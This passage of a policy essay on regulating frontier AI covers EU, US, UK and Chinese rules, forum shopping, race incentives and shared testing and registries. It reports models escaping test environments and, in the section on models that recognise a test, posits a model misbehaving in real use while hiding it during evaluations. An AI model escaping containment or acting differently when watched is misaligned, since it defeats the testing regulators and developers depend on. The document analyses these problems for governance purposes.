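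Internal use widens the difference. A drug maker earns nothing from an unapproved drug, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write software and help build the next model. The developer may get much of the model's value without entering any market, and a regulator with authority only over the market can do little about that use. In this respect the developer is like the embryo-editing clinic that never needs the FDA's approval.

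### The rules in early December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) writes that the AI Act's duties for developers of these models began to apply in 2025, but that the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's website, the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, and that all these powers apply wherever the developer is headquartered.

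A developer that moved its legal seat from San Francisco to Singapore would therefore still be subject to the Act unless it gave up its European customers. If its turnover were €40 billion, a quarter of it from the EU, the largest fine for one breach would be €1.2 billion, while leaving would cost it €10 billion in sales every year. It would rather pay an occasional fine than leave, so the power to restrict market access is probably a stronger deterrent than fines.

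The Commission has started cautiously. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November about models that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said a formal investigation was possible but did not announce one.

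Those escapes exposed a gap in the law. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so many experts think it does not cover the escapes. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a broader view, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. If the companies contest this, a court may have to decide. Even on the official's reading, the Commission could do little about a dangerous model that stayed inside the company.

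The Commission also has few enforcement staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares there were only about 35. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The FDA's rare inspections abroad deterred companies mainly because they had so much to lose, and the Commission may have to rely on the same deterrent.

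The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) instead describes executive orders and a growing body of state legislation. A president can revoke executive orders quickly. When Belfield wrote in 2024, an order by President Biden required American developers to notify the government of frontier training runs. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, report that the Trump administration revoked that order in January 2025. Developers were then free of the requirement without having to relocate.

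California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage severe risks. Unlike many other rules, it also covers risks from internal use, but it does not require approval before release. Anthropic wants the state to be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Slaughter and May's survey lists Illinois for its rules on AI in recruitment, which matter more to employers than to frontier developers.

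Congress may change this with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original bill would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed keeping stricter state laws. Her version would set a federal minimum, so a developer could no longer gain by choosing a state with no rules, though it could still avoid the states with the strictest rules.

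*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects that only a light-touch law could get past the president.

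The main federal arrangement is a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

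The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law either. Mondaq's *AI Governance At A Crossroads* describes how existing regulators, such as those for finance and data protection, apply shared principles within their own fields. No single authority oversees the developer of an AI model, even when a company that uses the model in a mortgage advice chatbot has a regulator.

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. They exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public in China, so they do not cover internal use either.

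### International bodies

None of the international bodies can stop a training run or a release. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, come closest to the technical work. Belfield listed ten countries and the EU's AI Office as members of their network in 2024. An institute can examine a model only if it has access, which is up to the developer unless a law requires it.

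The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments in August 2025. Floridi points out in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect in the International Governance* that the panel can only advise and cannot compel a company to disclose anything. In February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi Declaration, which is not binding and assigns no specific duties.

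The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This could matter more than another declaration with 88 signatories, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries. So far, they have not agreed on any common rule.

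The EU renewed its push for a global pact after the American elections, according to a Financial Times report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Campaigners have also asked the EU to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board.

### Have developers moved to escape the rules?

The evidence is thin, and there is no documented case of a frontier developer moving its company abroad to escape AI safety rules. The concern is common, though. Faveri and colleagues cite preventing "regulatory venue shopping" as one reason to make countries' AI rules consistent. Floridi writes that a multinational can choose the most lenient jurisdiction, but his detailed examples are of harmful government systems, such as Australia's unlawful scheme for recovering welfare debts, rather than companies that moved.

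The clearest example of relocation involves chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Chinese developers got around this by renting computing power on restricted chips in data centres outside China. Lau and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against the practice on 16 November 2026. Renting the chips abroad was regulatory arbitrage, but the developers wanted better chips, and nothing suggests that they were avoiding a safety review. The case shows that a company can move a training run abroad without moving itself or its staff.

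Some new data centres are also going abroad. *Data center diaspora* (Sunnucks) cites a Goldman Sachs analysis which suggests that local moratoriums could delay up to 45% of planned American data centres. The day after the November elections, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. One consultant expects training centres to go abroad more readily than centres that answer American users' requests, which have to stay nearby. Arnold Platz, the founder of an AI technology recycling firm in Hungary, calls the trend "diversification, not an exodus". The obstacles at home are electricity, water and local opposition, so this is not forum shopping either. But if American safety rules became strict, a developer that already had a large data centre in Malaysia could move a training run there at little extra cost, so C would be lower.

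Governments may try to attract AI developers even where the law is stricter. According to Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, Austria hoped to attract leading developers to the EU, which has a stricter AI law than the US, by offering legal stability after American politics had disrupted Anthropic's business. The invitation doesn't show that any developer moved, and Toma asks whether regulation could make up for the lack of American computing power.

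Developers have more often withheld products. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. In China, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to switch off humanlike custom agents before new rules took effect in July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. Withholding a product may deprive users of something useful or protect them from harm, but it doesn't change where the developer trains the model or which rules apply to the training.

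Threatening to leave is easier still. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but he retracted this within days. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the head of a technology trade association warns that some services may withdraw from American states where compliance is too difficult. He was arguing for a single national standard, so he had a reason to make the danger sound serious.

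Companies can also stay and fight a rule. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a version that a privacy group says lacks many of the old safety and testing requirements. The decision rule leaves out this option, but a developer that can get a weaker law at home by paying lawyers and lobbyists has no reason to pay for a move.

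The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because developers have had few strict rules to escape, the EU could not enforce its own rules until August 2026, and companies seldom disclose exactly where they trained a model. If a major country began to require approval before training or release, S would rise, and developers' behavior over the past few years would be a poor guide to what they did next.

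### The price of waiting

Competition gives a developer a reason to avoid strict rules even if complying with them is cheap. Suppose a safety test delays a model by three months. The delay costs the developer $1 billion in sales if its rivals wait too, and $5 billion if they don't, because customers switch to the newer models. Avoiding the test, by moving or in some other way, costs $1 billion, and a developer that gets caught loses $10 billion. (All these numbers are invented.)

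If everyone waits, S is no larger than C, and the developer has no reason to avoid the test even if nobody checks. If its rivals don't wait, the developer will avoid the test unless the chance of getting caught is at least (5 − 1) / 10 = 40%. A common rule can therefore do a lot of good with little inspection, provided it covers all the serious competitors.

Drug companies also race one another, but each needs approval from the same regulators before it can sell a drug. A careful company therefore rarely loses the market to a rival selling an untested drug, an assurance that AI developers don't have.

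Anthropic's policy shows the effect. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is understandable, since a pause by one company does little good if a less careful competitor overtakes it. But if every developer reasoned this way, only a clear leader would pause, and in a close race there may not be one.

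In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace. In the example above, one large rival that refuses to wait could bring the cost of waiting back towards $5 billion.

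An agreement between competitors to slow down may also break antitrust law. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption, but Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" and warned that the leading companies might be protecting their position. His concern is reasonable, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies are delaying a product for safety or to keep prices up. A government that set the pace itself would avoid some of this difficulty.

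Companies sometimes hold back a model despite competition. At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, though no law required it to. Zuckerberg could cite this as support, because a disaster would be expensive for the company that caused it. But a company's own incentive to wait will usually be too weak, because it bears only part of the damage if its model harms people who never bought it.

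### Do declarations weaken one another?

Floridi, a philosopher at Yale and Bologna, thinks the international response to AI has produced too many declarations. He compares this to inflation. Each declaration has less influence on what companies do when governments keep issuing them without enforcing any, just as each banknote buys less when a central bank prints money and the economy doesn't grow. Governments met at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi and promised cooperation each time. Floridi likens this to the boy who cried wolf, except that the wolf is real. People stop responding because they have learned that no action follows the warning.

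He also thinks the declarations do harm. The public assumes somebody is dealing with the problem, campaigners spend their limited time drafting principles, and companies can sign and carry on as before.

Floridi doesn't object to all soft law. What he calls iterative soft law prepares the way for binding rules, as decades of voluntary privacy principles did for the EU's data protection law. Substitutive soft law takes the place of binding rules. He suggests four signs for telling them apart while a text is still a draft:

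- It has an expiry date or a review procedure.
- It is explicitly a step towards a binding instrument, with a timetable.
- It gives specific duties to identifiable actors.
- It requires some monitoring or reporting.

He thinks a text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, and the New Delhi Declaration has none. He makes a partial exception for the OECD's AI principles, because its members already review one another's policies and the EU drew on the principles for the AI Act.

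The medical record supports Floridi on enforcement, since drug companies seem to have followed mainly the standards that regulators of major markets required. WHO's framework on genome editing also fits his view. It included a review date and specific tasks for WHO, but several of those tasks seem to have lapsed. He allows for this, since he considers the four signs necessary but not sufficient.

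The Declaration of Helsinki is harder for him to explain. It never had a timetable for becoming law, so by his test it should not have led to binding rules. Yet American and European regulations cited it, and many countries made ethics committee review compulsory. Repeated revision did not obviously weaken it either, since nearly all the regulators in Skierka and Michels's survey still called it relevant.

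One explanation is that the World Medical Association kept improving one text, while the AI summits keep producing new ones. A regulator or an ethics committee could adopt the Declaration of Helsinki and update the reference later. When CIOMS and others added their own texts, sponsors gained some room to choose the most convenient one. That is closer to the problem Floridi describes.

He may also be too quick to dismiss the 2024 Seoul summit, where leading developers made voluntary safety commitments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and California now requires large developers to publish one. Nobody has shown that the summit caused the law, and the Seoul statement set no timetable for a binding rule. But the order of events is what one would expect if voluntary practice had made such a rule easier to write.

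## Shared tests and accepted results for frontier AI

At the Seoul summit, leading developers promised to publish their safety policies, but each could set its own risk thresholds. A body for AI modelled on the ICH would go further by having regulators and developers agree on how to test a model and document the results. Each regulator would accept results produced that way but, as with medicines, could still decide not to approve the product.

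### One model, step by step

Suppose a Californian developer has finished a model and wants to sell it in the United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom. Authorities in all four want to know whether the model can break into a company's network without human help. The table shows how much of the procedure they could use today.

| Step | What exists in late 2026 | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
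| Agreed test methods | Joint exercises and guidance from safety institutes | Tests specified closely enough for two testers to get the same result |
| Accredited tester | Government institutes, developers' own teams, general schemes for accrediting laboratories | Accreditation for testing frontier models |
| One evaluation file | Developers' own reports | A common format that includes the raw records |
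| Acceptance by several authorities | Promises to share results and work towards recognition | A commitment to rely on tests from another country |
| Inspection | EU powers to demand documents and access; mostly voluntary access elsewhere | Inspections on behalf of all the authorities |
| Withdrawal of acceptance | New checks after major updates, in Japanese government purchasing | A joint procedure |

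The authorities would first have to agree on the test. Suppose the model breaks in on one attempt out of ten. A tester who allows a single attempt has a 10% chance of seeing a break-in, while one who allows ten attempts has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Their reports on the same model could look very different. Government institutes met a similar problem in November 2024, in their first joint exercise, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the exercise raised concerns that minor differences in method could affect the results.

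These institutes belong to a ten-member network that includes all four authorities in the example. In December 2025 the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third tested AI agents, which plan and use tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes that exercise, which covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. The closest thing to an agreed method is NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which gives institutes guidance on running automated tests of language models well but does not set a test that a model must pass.

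The next step is to find a tester that all four authorities trust. In forestry, more than forty organisations certify companies against the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council, and a single accreditation body checks the certifiers. A similar system could work for AI, and some of the arrangements it would need already exist. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of countries' AI rules, records whether each country's accreditation body has signed a mutual recognition arrangement under IAF or ILAC, the international associations of such bodies. These arrangements help a Japanese authority to trust a laboratory that a British body has accredited. Experts would still have to define the tests before any body could accredit a laboratory to run them.

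For now, government institutes do much of the outside testing. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers often give it models with reduced safeguards or none, to let testers see what the models can do.

The tester would put the results into one file that identifies the exact version of the model, lists the safeguards that were switched off, and records every attempt, including the failures. Developers already publish reports on new models, often called system cards, but they largely choose what to include. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests building the file from modules that a developer could adapt to each jurisdiction. It also warns that countries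 expect different kinds of evidence, and that broad legal requirements are hard to translate into technical claims an auditor can check. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) describes a prototype with a common machine-readable format for the EU's regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI systems under supervision. Its developers hope the format will allow comparisons across member states but have not yet shown that it does.

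The EU could use the file to check whether the developer had met its duty under the AI Act to test the model against deliberate attacks. Japan could use it when deciding whether to buy the model, because its 2026 guideline on government purchasing requires testing. The United Kingdom could read the file but has no frontier AI law under which to act on it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the most important gap outside the EU is that governments can run tests but lack the authority to require them.

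Governments have so far promised much less than accepting each other's test results. Countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit shared an ambition to exchange evaluation results "where relevant", according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that the United Kingdom and Canada agreed in October 2026 to work on compatible security standards "to enable recognition". Neither text requires anyone to rely on a foreign test.

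Inspectors would then check the file, for example by reading the full logs of a few randomly chosen attempts and running the same tests again. They could also test the public version of the model. If it refuses 70 out of 100 dangerous requests and the model in the file refused 95, the developer has probably changed something. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends this kind of repeat test. It also describes secure hardware that could prove a developer was running the tested model, but says existing hardware is probably not secure enough for rival states to rely on.

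Finally, the authorities would withdraw their acceptance if they found fabricated results, or if the developer had changed the model so much that the file no longer described it. As with drugs, the developer would have more to lose if the authorities acted together. But each authority would need the power to close its market, and of the four, only the EU clearly has that power over a frontier model's risks.

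### Certifying countries or inspecting companies

Mutual acceptance would do little to stop a developer from moving to a country with no rules and continuing to sell from there. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) addresses this more directly by proposing an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country would have to put minimum standards into law and show that it could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

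The idea comes partly from aviation. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, but it cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short of the UN agency's standards. Governments therefore have a strong reason to fix poor oversight, even though the UN agency cannot punish them itself.

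Trager and colleagues sketch a system of national licences for large models, the companies that train them and big data centres. They suggest 10²⁴ operations as a possible threshold for models, which they expect regulators to adjust. This is a hundredth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. They also suggest making trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept buying from an AI haven would lose its own certificate. This would make punishing violators the default, whereas under most international agreements somebody must first find the political will to do it.

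This is the strongest proposal against forum shopping, because a developer that moved to a haven would lose both customers and chips. It is also the hardest to apply. A customs officer can't tell whether the engineers who designed a car used an uncertified model, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The arrangement also depends on the largest markets staying in it, because if one left, others might follow.

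Belfield proposes that an International AI Agency monitor companies and data centres directly, and perhaps inspect them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear plants. As an incentive, a separate agreement would let countries buy large quantities of the most advanced chips only if the agency had found them compliant. Only a few countries control the chip supply chain, so a small group could enforce this. Stockpiling would not help a country for long, because chips soon become outdated.

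Belfield expected the agency to grow in five phases:

1. Safety institutes test the new frontier models.
2. They share information and methods through their network.
3. Governments agree on safeguards at the AI summits.
4. The agency checks whether companies keep their promises, partly by monitoring data centres remotely.
5. Auditors visit the largest data centres.

Governments have done much of the first and some of the second. The third seems to be going slowly, since the New Delhi Declaration assigns no specific duties. The nuclear precedent also gives little reason to expect speed, because the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency was founded.

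The choice between the two proposals is partly about whom to trust. Trager and colleagues leave a company's secrets with its home regulator, which makes their plan easier for the United States to accept. But a government may be lenient with its own leading company, and Belfield's inspectors would be more likely to notice if it were. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) consider a body that would set standards, help countries follow them and possibly monitor compliance. They doubt that it could easily persuade countries to take part or keep up with changing risks, and both doubts also apply to the other two proposals.

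### Who should write the tests?

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could write standards with help from AI safety institutes. The third is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish technical standards on many subjects. The paper's ratings of the groups are judgements, not measurements.

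| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and allies that signed the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and test methods |
| The United States and China, perhaps with those allies | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The ISO/IEC committee, with members from around the world | Low | High | Low | Terminology and technical compatibility |

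The first group most resembles the early ICH, which also began with rich countries and had trouble looking representative. The three groups could work in parallel, and the allies could later submit their standards to ISO and IEC.

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, provides the best evidence on what the traditional standards bodies can do. They interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards, people who use them and people from competing organisations, using fairness in large language models as a case study. The interviewees generally respected bodies such as ISO for their procedures and wide membership, but saw four problems.

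Few companies adopt international AI standards, partly because so many similar documents compete with them. Countries also differ on the values involved in fairness. One interviewee pointed out that a standard built on an American rule of thumb for fair selection would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom. Small companies, campaigners and poorer countries struggle to take part in writing standards. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop, and efforts to include more people have slowed the process further, because newcomers sometimes reopen nearly settled questions.

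Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should handle settled, "trailing-edge" matters, such as how a company organises its risk management, while safety institutes and industry consortia should write the "leading-edge" specifications, such as the tests themselves. They doubt that faster procedures at ISO would be fast enough, and fear that these would weaken the consensus that gives its standards authority. They also decide against leaving everything to newer organisations, as happened with internet standards, because internet companies needed compatible systems, whereas AI companies have much less commercial reason to agree on safety. A clear division would also leave companies less room to choose whichever standard suited them.

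The interviewers chose people for their variety, so the study can't show how common each opinion is. Fairness is also an unusually contested subject. Countries that disagree about fair hiring may well agree that a model should not hack into banks, so differences in values probably matter less for dangerous abilities than for fairness. Speed is at least as much of a problem for dangerous abilities. The proposed division of labour seems sensible, but somebody has to make sure the tests fit the broader standard, and Roberts and Ziosi found only weak links between the safety institutes and the traditional bodies. In the ICH, by contrast, the same regulators adopt both the main text and its annexes.

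### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators of AI models are still working out what to test, how to build the tests and how to bring out everything a model can do, whereas drug inspectors already know what a proper blood-pressure record looks like. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) deals with this problem, which has no close equivalent in drug trials.

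Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. It will misbehave in only 0.5% of test runs. A tester who does 200 runs has a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the model recognised none of the tests, the chance would be less than one in 20,000.

Mutual acceptance makes such a mistake more serious, because all four authorities would rely on the same misleading file. If each did its own 200 runs, the chance that all four missed the problem would be about 2%. Repeating an AI evaluation harms nobody and may find something new, whereas repeating a drug trial exposes more patients to an untested medicine for little benefit.

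The best reply is that one tester could do 800 runs and get the same 2%, and that the authorities could require several different methods in every file. This works only if the model fails to recognise some of the tests. Asking the tester to report signs of recognition would help, but a developer's training may teach the model to stop writing "this is a test" without changing how it behaves.

The reply is much stronger for bad results than for good ones. If a model breaks into a network during a properly run test, it has the ability, whatever it believed about the situation. If it fails to break in, the authorities learn much less. They could therefore start by accepting one another's findings of danger, while still running their own tests when another authority's result is clean. Developers would like this less than full acceptance, since clean results are the ones they want other countries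 to accept.

### Years of drafting, months between models

If a developer releases a new frontier model every six months, an ISO standard that takes 18 to 36 months to write will arrive three to six models late. ISO typically revises its standards every five years, or once every ten models at that pace, although a committee can start a revision earlier.

A common answer is to fix the principles and put the details in annexes that can be revised quickly. The principles might require testers to use the most capable version of a model and report every attempt. The annex would list the current tests and expire after, say, six months. The ICH has divided E6 in a similar way, but its second annex took 19 months to go from draft to final text, which would be far too slow for frontier AI.

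The institutes' network has done better. Its members discussed automated evaluations in San Diego in December 2025. In February, NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, described a preliminary consensus, and the guidance was ready by July. Agreement was probably easier because no company's right to sell a product depended on it.

A law that cited one version of the annex would soon go out of date, as the American rule on foreign drug studies did. Each authority could instead adopt a new annex by a short notice, unless it objected within a month. That would give a small group of technical experts considerable power, but the authorities would keep a veto. With this arrangement, the reply works for test methods but not for deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question that experts should not settle in an annex. The arrangement would also take time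 to set up. The roadmap for governments in Faveri and colleagues' report places cross-border integration in months 36 to 60.

### Developers who help to write the rules

Developers know things about their models that regulators need to learn, so excluding them would produce worse tests. But they can also assign far more people to standards work than campaign groups can. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while campaigners struggle to find five. Some companies also place staff on several national committees, which gives them influence over more than one country's vote. OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from this work, and have preferred to work through newer, faster organisations.

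The ICH lets companies help with drafting but gives only regulators the final vote. The Forest Stewardship Council divides voting power in its assembly equally among environmental, social and economic chambers. Either arrangement would prevent developers from adopting a weak test by themselves.

Voting rules solve only part of the problem. The FDA can refuse a drug if the company withholds data. The British AI Security Institute, however, relies on voluntary agreements for access to models, so it has reason to worry that a company will respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model. A legal right to test models would protect the Institute's independence more than an extra seat for campaigners would. If the Institute had that right and public money paid for the campaigners' time, the ICH's answer could work reasonably well.

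### Little reason to comply

The ICH spared drug companies from running some trials that regulators already required. But AI developers face few compulsory tests, so a common file would save them little work. In some industries, a large customer can force its suppliers to meet a standard. Roberts and Ziosi think this is less likely in AI because customers are spread across many sectors.

Governments could create the missing incentive. Japan does so on a small scale through its purchasing guideline. In the EU, companies that follow the European standards for the AI Act will be presumed to comply with it, which gives companies facing large fines a reason to follow them. The chip restrictions proposed by Belfield and the trade restrictions proposed by Trager and colleagues would be stronger incentives.

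These replies show how compliance could be made commercially worthwhile, but for most developers in most countries it is not yet. If two or three large markets first required tests, developers would have good reason to ask for a single set, as drug companies did. A body that offered mutual acceptance before anyone required the tests would be of little use to them. Even if the requirements came first, mutual acceptance would not reach a model that a developer used only internally, unless the law covered such use.

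### Results that governments keep secret

A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker, and a government may want to keep the model's abilities for itself. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report from September 2026 that the White House had asked the two companies not to share new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared. Earlier that month, Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

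The British institute seems to have recovered at least some of its access. In October it was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If the United States can delay a close ally's tests, a less trusted country has little reason to expect to see the full file.

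Trager and colleagues would let the home regulator do the sensitive work and share only what other countries needed. They cite the IAEA, which restricts sensitive national intelligence to a few staff, makes them sign confidentiality agreements and punishes breaches. An AI body might also consider a test that one government recommended without a full technical explanation, although other governments would have less reason to adopt it.

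This could be enough between close allies. The United Kingdom and Canada already plan to exchange sensitive reports on AI security through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership they share with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. But an authority that cannot see the records has to trust that its ally is not protecting one of its own companies. The United States and China are unlikely to trust each other that far, so they would do better to begin with something that reveals less about their models, such as common plans for responding to incidents.

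## Registration, double review and incident reporting for frontier AI

Countries that won't share full test results might still agree to register models and warn each other about incidents, because a government can learn that a training run is about to start, or that a model has broken into one of its websites, without learning how to repeat the break-in. Medicine has long experience with registries and some experience with review in two countries. It offers less precedent for reporting incidents across borders, since WHO's overview of its genome-editing work gives no indication that the reporting channel its committee asked for was created.

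### What a developer would register

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, complained that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. They wanted developers to report each large model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The developer would keep the model and the data. A year later, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further in *AI Model Registries*. Their registry entries would also include the computing power used, the security measures, any test results and the developer's methods for monitoring the model after release. Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public, and would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Neither proposal makes registration a licence, so a developer could register an alarming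 model and release it the next day.

Registration before release comes too late for anything that goes wrong during training. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) is about this earlier stage. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training where appropriate, and to give trusted bodies such as their home governments the details they couldn't publish. The table gives the main items on Belfield's list of information to share.

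| Entry before training | What a government could do with it | Why a developer might object |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Have testers ready when training ends | Rivals could guess the release date |
| Expected computing power | See whether the run crosses a legal threshold | It hints at costs and performance |
| Training data | Check for biological data that could make the model dangerous | Rivals could copy the sources, and copyright holders could sue |
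| Expected abilities and risks | Prepare police, schools or cyber defences | Rivals learn how good the model should be |
| Site, owner and power supply of the data centre | Check that no run is going on unannounced | It may help attackers |
| Security measures | Judge whether spies could steal the model | It may show attackers the weak points |
| Testers and the time they will get | Judge whether the testing is serious | Hardly any reason, since developers publish this later |

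The date of a registry entry matters as much as its content. An entry filed after the training run, like He Jiankui's late entry in China's trial registry, can help an investigator but cannot prevent anything.

### Which models, and what happens to the rest

Hadfield and colleagues put the threshold slightly above the abilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. McKernon and colleagues wanted to exclude every model released before their report and include the next generation. Both thresholds are now out of date, as any fixed level of ability will be. Computing power is also a more practical trigger before training, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use but can only predict what the model will be able to do. The American FRONTIER Act would set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A developer might stay under it by doing less initial training and more afterwards. McKernon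 and colleagues' proposal would help here, because the entry would also cover retraining and later stages.

The penalty for not registering would fall partly on customers. Hadfield and colleagues propose making it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or to use its services, so a customer such as a bank would ask its supplier for proof of registration. McKernon and colleagues also rely mainly on customers to check, backed by fines set as a percentage of the developer's turnover.

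This resembles medical journals' refusal to publish unregistered trials, and it discourages forum shopping for the same reason. A developer that moved to a country without a registry would still have to register wherever its customers were. In the decision rule, L would rise without anyone having to inspect a foreign data centre. But as with the journals, this works only if people check. A bank with lawyers will probably ask for proof of registration, but a teenager who downloads a model's weights will not. If a developer uses a model only internally, it has no customers who could check.

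### Public or confidential?

Developers will object most to disclosing their secrets. The EU's draft law at the time would have put details of each model in a public database. Hadfield and colleagues instead wanted developers to report only to governments, which would protect trade secrets where appropriate and share other information with the public. Belfield would decide item by item what to make public. For example, a company might state publicly that its security was good enough but give the details only to its home government. He doubts the paperwork would be much of a burden, because companies already have this information before they start such an expensive training run. He also thinks telling the public or a government should not raise the antitrust problem that arises when competitors exchange plans in private.

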